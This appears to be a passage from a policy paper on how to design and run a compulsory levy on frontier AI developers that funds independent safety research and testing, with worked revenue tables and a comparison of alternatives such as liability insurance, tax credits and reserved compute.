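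Substitution can offset new funding only up to the amount of existing funding. Britain's research councils had been awarding only about £600,000 a year for gambling research, so stopping entirely would offset about 3% of a programme worth £20 million a year. GambleAware was spending about £9 million a year on research, most of it from gambling companies, so the true increase is probably £11 million to £16 million. Legislators seem to have diverted between 30 and 50 cents of each dollar earmarked for schools, even though parents and teachers defend school budgets. A small research field that already receives public grants might lose a larger share.

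### How far the comparison can go

Twelve cases are too few to separate the effects of the rate, the base, the politics and the legal form, because almost all of these differ from one case to the next. The cases are also levies that somebody litigated, audited or argued about, mostly in rich countries and Latin America, so they aren't a random sample and could easily leave out levies that worked without dispute or failed early.

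The information about the cases is also uneven. In 1982 the International Publishers Association noted that UNESCO's questionnaire on public-domain fees contained no figures for the money they raised, and that several countries with a fee hadn't replied. More than forty years later, the income from the French, Brazilian and Mexican fees is still unknown. Several of the best sources were not neutral either. Marzetti wanted Argentina's fee abolished, and Chaves had helped to write Brazil's.

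Nine of the twelve levies paid for culture, mostly for artists and film-makers. Cinema owners might resent paying for other people's films, but they weren't paying for evidence that cinemas were harmful. Only the EU platform fee and the British gambling levy pay for scrutiny of the companies that fund them. The EU fee dates from 2023 and the British levy from 2025, so neither has yet faced a government determined to abolish it, and the British levy has not yet led to much published research that could cost the payers money.

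## A levy on AI developers, worked through

Suppose Congress wanted to raise $180 million a year from frontier developers for independent safety research and testing, about twice what Britain's AI Security Institute receives. The industry could easily afford it, since Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion from July to September 2026. Almost any levy base would raise the money, so the choice of base mainly affects which companies pay and how much the fund has left after a bad year.

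### What to charge

The table shows what four developers would have owed for that quarter. Three columns apply a rate of 0.1%, and the last divides a budget of $45 million, a quarter of the yearly total, in proportion to AI revenue. Google's cloud revenue is used in place of its AI revenue, which is a crude substitute because it includes ordinary data storage and leaves out whatever AI adds to search advertising.

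| Developer | 0.1% of AI revenue | 0.1% of operating profit | 0.1% of capital spending | Share of a $45m budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0m | Nothing | Probably little | $11.7m |
| OpenAI | $10.0m | Nothing | Probably little | $6.9m |
| Google | $30.7m | $40.6m | About $50m | $21.2m |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | $7.6m | Something | $16.4m | $5.2m |
| Total | $65.2m | At least $40.6m | About $66m | $45m |

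*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes Anthropic's results from the filing for its share sale. The other results come from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Google's capital spending is a quarter of the $195 billion to $205 billion it expects to spend in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

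All four developers would owe a substantial amount under a levy on revenue. Sales are hard to hide, and a company would owe the levy even if it made a loss. If the levy covered total revenue, Google's parent, Alphabet, would owe about $128 million for the quarter, nearly four times as much as the other three together, mostly because of search advertising. A levy on AI revenue alone would avoid charging for search advertising, but it would collect almost nothing from Meta, which trains large models and earns its money from advertising. It would also miss any well-funded laboratory that has little to sell yet. A minimum fee for every developer above a computing threshold would cover both.

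A revenue levy can also charge the same money twice. SpaceX's AI revenue includes income from leasing out computers and from reported deals with Anthropic and Google (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic spends $20 of it on SpaceX's computers, the levy applies to $120 of sales. The statute could avoid this by covering only sales of models and of products built on them. SpaceX would then owe less than the table shows.

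Anthropic and OpenAI would owe nothing under a levy on profit for this quarter. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Anthropic lost $567 million after making $974 million in the previous quarter, so a 0.1% levy would have raised about $1 million for the spring and nothing for the summer. Part of the change was a $2 billion charge for matching employees' gifts to charity, which Nolan (2026) describes as a non-cash item in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Without it, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

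Net profit, which the EU uses for the cap on its platform fee, is even less suitable. Alphabet's revenue rose by 25% over the year and its operating profit by 30%, but its net profit fell by 24%, mainly because it lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings after gaining $10.7 billion on them a year earlier. A levy on net profit would therefore have raised about a quarter less from Alphabet for the safety fund.

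A levy on capital spending would raise about as much from these four companies as one on AI revenue, but Google and SpaceX would pay nearly all of it, because Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computers. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, according to the research firm Sacra. In 2025 OpenAI paid close to half of its $34 billion in costs to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The owners of the computers could add the levy to the rent, so the developers renting them would probably bear some of it, but it would be hard to tell how much.

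This base does include Meta, which expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Koivula and Tlaie proposed a rate of 0.05% for their voluntary fund in 2025. At that rate, the four companies would owe $360 million to $370 million a year if all of their spending counted as AI spending.

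Training compute is closest to the activity that creates the danger, but the leading developers don't normally publish how much they use. Suppose the law charged $1 million for every 10^26 operations. The developer of a model trained with five times that amount would owe $5 million. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) puts improvements in algorithmic efficiency at about 400% a year. If the developer could train an equally good model a year later with a fifth of the operations, the levy would fall to $1 million.

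Ball also notes that many thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have missed them, since these models get much of their ability from extra training at the end. For such reasons, Ball argues for regulating companies rather than individual models. The same argument supports basing the levy on a company's revenue and using compute only to help decide who counts as a frontier developer.

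A fixed budget also requires a rule for dividing the cost among developers. AI revenue is probably the best basis, though the statute should specify audited figures. In October, for example, OpenAI put its annualised revenue, an estimate of a year's sales, at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

### Income that falls by 40%

A year before the quarter in the table, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion. The quarterly amount raised by a 0.1% levy would have risen from $1.4 million to $17 million in twelve months, much faster than a small research field can usefully grow. Revenue could also fall. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, though extra usage more than made up for it.

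The next table uses an invented industry whose AI revenue grows to $300 billion a year, then falls by 40% and recovers slowly. It compares three ways of running the fund:

- The fund charges 0.1% of revenue and spends each year's income as it arrives.
- It charges the same 0.1% but spends the average of that year's income and the previous two years' income, and keeps the rest in a reserve. In the first two years it averages only the years it has.
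- It has a fixed budget of $180 million a year and divides that among the developers pro rata.

| Year | Industry revenue | Spending as received | Spending at three-year average | Reserve at year end | Spending with fixed budget | Rate needed for fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60bn | $60m | $60m | $0 | $180m | 0.30% |
| 2 | $120bn | $120m | $90m | $30m | $180m | 0.15% |
| 3 | $180bn | $180m | $120m | $90m | $180m | 0.10% |
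| 4 | $300bn | $300m | $200m | $190m | $180m | 0.06% |
| 5 | $180bn | $180m | $220m | $150m | $180m | 0.10% |
| 6 | $180bn | $180m | $220m | $110m | $180m | 0.10% |
| 7 | $210bn | $210m | $190m | $130m | $180m | 0.09% |

If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computers and support staff, a fund that spends money as it arrives can pay 600 people in year 4 but only 360 in year 5. Most of the 240 who lose their jobs would probably find work with developers, if the developers were still hiring. The fund would also have to avoid promising three-year grants in the years when it has the most money.

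Averaging works much better for researchers. Spending rises in the year of the crash and doesn't fall until year 7, when it drops by 14%. But the reserve reaches $190 million, nearly a year's spending. French ministers took money from the film fund when its reserves looked too large, and a government short of money in year 5 would be tempted to do the same.

With the fixed budget, spending never changes and the fund needs only a small reserve for late payments and lawsuits. The payers bear the risk instead. Their rate rises from 0.06% to 0.10% in the year their sales collapse, although the total bill stays at $180 million. The first year is the hardest, because the industry is still small and pays 0.30%. A legal maximum of 0.2% would limit the fund to $120 million that year, and would not affect it again unless industry revenue fell below $90 billion, 70% below its peak.

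A fixed budget with a maximum rate therefore looks like the best design for research. Its main weakness is that the budget doesn't grow with the industry, so the legislature would have to review it every few years and could cut it each time. Linking the budget to inflation in the statute would at least keep its real value from falling if the legislature neglected to review it.

### Who should give out the money

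A regulator is well suited to buying tests because it knows what it must find out to decide whether a developer has obeyed the law, and it can demand documents. It is less suited to funding open-ended research because it will tend to choose questions that help with its next decision, and it has little reason to pay for a study showing that its own rules have failed. Political pressure is also a danger, as the American testing center's recent silence suggests.

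A research council would bring the ready-made expertise that led Britain to choose one for its gambling research. However, a two-year wait like Britain's would ruin an evaluation of a particular model, but would matter much less for research into how models come to deceive people. Research councils also mainly fund universities, whereas some of the best-known AI evaluators, such as METR, are non-profits. These non-profits would have a minor role under a limit like Britain's 30% cap for charities and businesses.

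A body run by the developers would have the most technical knowledge and could probably start soonest, but its members would choose which of their own weaknesses to examine. It could reasonably pay for testing software that every evaluator uses, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, because a tool that others can inspect is hard to bias secretly.

An independent foundation could fund universities and non-profits on the same terms and move faster than a research council. Finding a board without the conflicts of interest that affect the French film commissions would be difficult. The foundation could recruit some members from neighbouring fields such as statistics, nuclear safety and medicine, bar current grant-holders from the board, and publish every award. It could also set aside a share of its funding for first-time applicants.

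The best arrangement is probably for the regulator to buy the tests the law requires and for a foundation to pay for research. If the statute gave a third of the $180 million to the regulator, the foundation would have $120 million. Ministers should not be able to change the shares on their own, as they apparently can with Britain's gambling levy. In the United States, the foundation would probably need a federal agency overseeing it for legal reasons, so the statute would also have to say which of the foundation's decisions the agency could overrule.

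Both bodies would need rules on publication from the start. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings that only the developer receives, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They argue that without early limits, officials tend to classify more and more. A developer could also abuse the confidential level, so the statute should limit how long findings stay confidential.

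### A few payers who could leave

Four or five companies would pay nearly all of a levy on frontier developers, and each could afford years of litigation and could probably get a meeting with a minister. The fund would also lose a noticeable share of its income if one of them failed. OpenAI pays 15% of the budget in the first table, so if it closed, the others would each have to pay about 18% more to keep the budget the same.

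Developers can also threaten to move abroad. The simplest defence is to charge them according to where their customers are, as the EU does with its platform fee and Britain with its gambling levy. A developer that moved its headquarters from California to Dubai would then owe the same on its American sales. Anthropic would have to stop selling to American customers to avoid its levy of about $47 million a year.

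The threat to leave is more credible against a charge on training compute, because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. It is also more credible against a small country, whose customers a developer could do without. Even then, as with the casinos that left Britain, the levy is probably not the main reason to leave. Developers seem more likely to leave because of a rule that delays their products than because of a 0.1% charge.

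### If safety work slows development

If a study paid for by the levy finds a serious danger and the government responds by making developers slow down, the fund should not lose its income as a result.

The model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, helps to show how the money a levy raises would depend on what is levied. A laboratory in the model puts 50% of its computing power into building more capable AI, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. If a regulator cut the first share to 40% and the laboratory gave the difference to customers, a levy on the compute used to build new models would raise a fifth less. A levy on revenue might raise more for a while, because customers would have 22% more computing power. Anthropic could probably sell the extra capacity, since it has said that demand for computing power has historically exceeded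 what it had available.

Revenue would probably fall later, as customers waited longer for better models. Capital spending might fall sooner, since companies build data centres in expectation of future growth. A fixed budget would not fall unless the levy reached its maximum rate, which is another argument for fixing the budget.

### Access to models and staff

Developers control access to their models, so a fund could have plenty of money but no models to test. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues propose covering both funding and access in one agreement.

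A compulsory levy already prevents a developer from withdrawing the money, so the law would mainly have to secure evaluators' access to models. It could specify how many weeks evaluators get before a release, whether they can see a model's internals, and when they can publish. Choosing a penalty for a developer that refuses is harder. Doubling its levy would cost Anthropic another $47 million a year, and a company might pay that to keep an embarrassing result private. A ban on releasing the model until the evaluators have finished would be much more effective, but it would turn a funding law into a licensing law, which developers would fight much harder.

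Legislators who can't pass such a ban could at least require the fund to publish every refusal. This would cost almost nothing and give journalists, customers and investors a reason to ask questions.

People are also scarce. If there are 400 full-time safety evaluators, in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimate, $180 million would pay each of them $450,000 a year. Spending the full amount immediately would therefore mostly raise the salaries of people already doing the work. The fund could start at perhaps $60 million and grow over four years while it trained more people.

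Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships that students repay by working in evaluation for a time, a method American intelligence agencies have used to compete with private salaries. They also want conflict-of-interest rules so that evaluators don't treat the job as a step towards working for a developer. A long ban on joining developers could put off talented people, though, because they would give up the chance of a much larger salary. A short ban, along with a rule against evaluating any company where the person is applying for a job, would probably achieve most of the benefit.

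### General taxation and philanthropy

The strongest alternative to a levy is funding from the ordinary government budget. Everyone would benefit from avoiding an AI disaster, so there is a good case for everyone paying. The income wouldn't depend on AI sales, and courts would have less to object to. The US government could also easily afford $180 million. Yet Congress gave its own testing center no more than $10 million for 2026, and Spain and Finland cut budget payments that few voters would miss.

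Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, compared with a statutory rate of 21%. These rates weaken an objection developers might raise, that they already pay for public research through their taxes. He also cites a poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. A levy might therefore be easier to pass than an increase in the ordinary research budget, although voters who support the tax may not care what it pays for.

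Philanthropy could soon provide much more money than a levy of this size. In a single quarter, Anthropic recorded a $2 billion charge for matching donations, about eleven times the yearly budget proposed here. Some of the money will presumably go to AI safety, and philanthropists can act within weeks and fund unpopular ideas. But the matching program doubles gifts from people who work for a developer, many of whom probably still own its shares. Even sincere donors may prefer research that doesn't threaten the company. A crash that cut a levy's revenue would also reduce these donors' wealth, while a fixed budget would keep funding research.

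### Compulsory liability insurance

Legislators have recently favoured private verifiers that developers hire. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit their risk management. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme for up to five such verifiers. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects such verifiers to become lenient, as the credit-rating agencies did.

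Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the danger and lose the client if it overestimated it, so it would have a financial reason to examine the developer carefully. It could also require the developer to fix problems as a condition of cover. Policies would last one year, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment.

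American car insurers pay for an institute that tests car safety. Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers worried about electricity. AI insurers could fund evaluators in the same way, and the evaluators would then work for insurers that want accurate results. Insurance also has an advantage over a levy on revenue, because developers with more dangerous models would pay more.

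Insurers have too little incentive to prevent extreme catastrophes. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance each year that a developer's model causes $1 trillion of damage, and the insurer has $20 billion to pay claims. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can lose only $20 billion, so its expected loss is $20 million a year, or 2% of the expected damage. Weil accepts this and suggests further measures, including punitive damages for near misses and making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. He also wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones.

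He makes a reasonable case that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring, also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. But insurers would have little reason to pay for ten years of basic research that their competitors could use for free. A government could use both insurance and a levy, since insurance looks better for testing a developer's everyday practices and worse for open-ended research and the most extreme risks.

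### Tax credits for safety work

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a 25% tax credit for developers that spend more on safety and security research than they did in the previous year. The group's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would also require these developers to publish their findings, with redactions for security, and to keep a public policy on managing the risks of their models. The credit would expire after ten years.

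Suppose a developer spent $100 million on such research last year and $140 million this year. If the credit applies only to the increase, it is worth $10 million. If it applies to all the spending once the developer passes last year's total, it is worth $35 million. The proposal's wording allows either reading. Under both, a developer that keeps spending $140 million receives no credit the following year, so it might do better by raising and cutting its budget in alternate years. Legislators could fix this by comparing each year's spending with the average of several previous years.

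The larger problem is that a developer with no profit owes no corporate income tax, so the credit doesn't help it unless the government pays the credit in cash or lets the company save it for later. The qualifying research also includes bias, data privacy and collaboration between people and AI, so developers could claim for work they would have done anyway to improve their products. Credits may well increase the total amount of safety research, and they need no new agency, but the developer still chooses the research questions and taxpayers cover part of the cost.

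Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, propose combining credits with rising tax penalties for companies that don't comply with safety requirements, and spending the penalties on public safety research, according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*. The income would be unreliable, despite the idea's appeal, because the research would lose its funding if the penalties made companies comply.

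### A required share of research, or of computing power

In 2023 leading AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research funding on safety and ethical use, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers*. This would move far more money than a 0.1% levy on revenue. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Gan calculates from its accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went on things other than serving paying customers. If all of that counted as research, a third of it would be about $2.2 billion in six months. The levy would have raised $16 million from Anthropic.

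But somebody has to decide what counts as safety research. Gan points out that it is hard to distinguish from capabilities research, and that real safety work can make a model more capable. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. With billions of dollars at stake, companies would have an incentive to count such work as safety research. The record of voluntary promises isn't encouraging either. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, and disbanded the team less than a year later.

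A required share has an advantage, because a developer's own staff have full access to its models and can change how it trains the next one, while outsiders can only report what they find. But the company would control the research, so a required share can't replace independent work.

Computing power reserved for outside researchers comes closer to doing so. If Anthropic had set aside 1% of its compute in the third quarter, that compute would have been worth about $99 million, almost six times what the company would have owed on revenue at 0.1%. Researchers with a cash grant may have to rent computers at short notice, which Anthropic found significantly more expensive than its long-term contracts. According to research that Gan cites, computing power is also fairly easy to measure, and a cloud provider can tell training from everyday use, so a regulator could check whether a developer had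 kept its promise.

Reserved computing power can't be used to pay salaries, though. A developer that hosts outside researchers on its own machines could also watch what they do or give them the slowest hours. It would be safer for the developer to pay for capacity at a separate cloud company and for the foundation to decide who uses it. Researchers still couldn't access closed models unless the developer agreed or the law required it.
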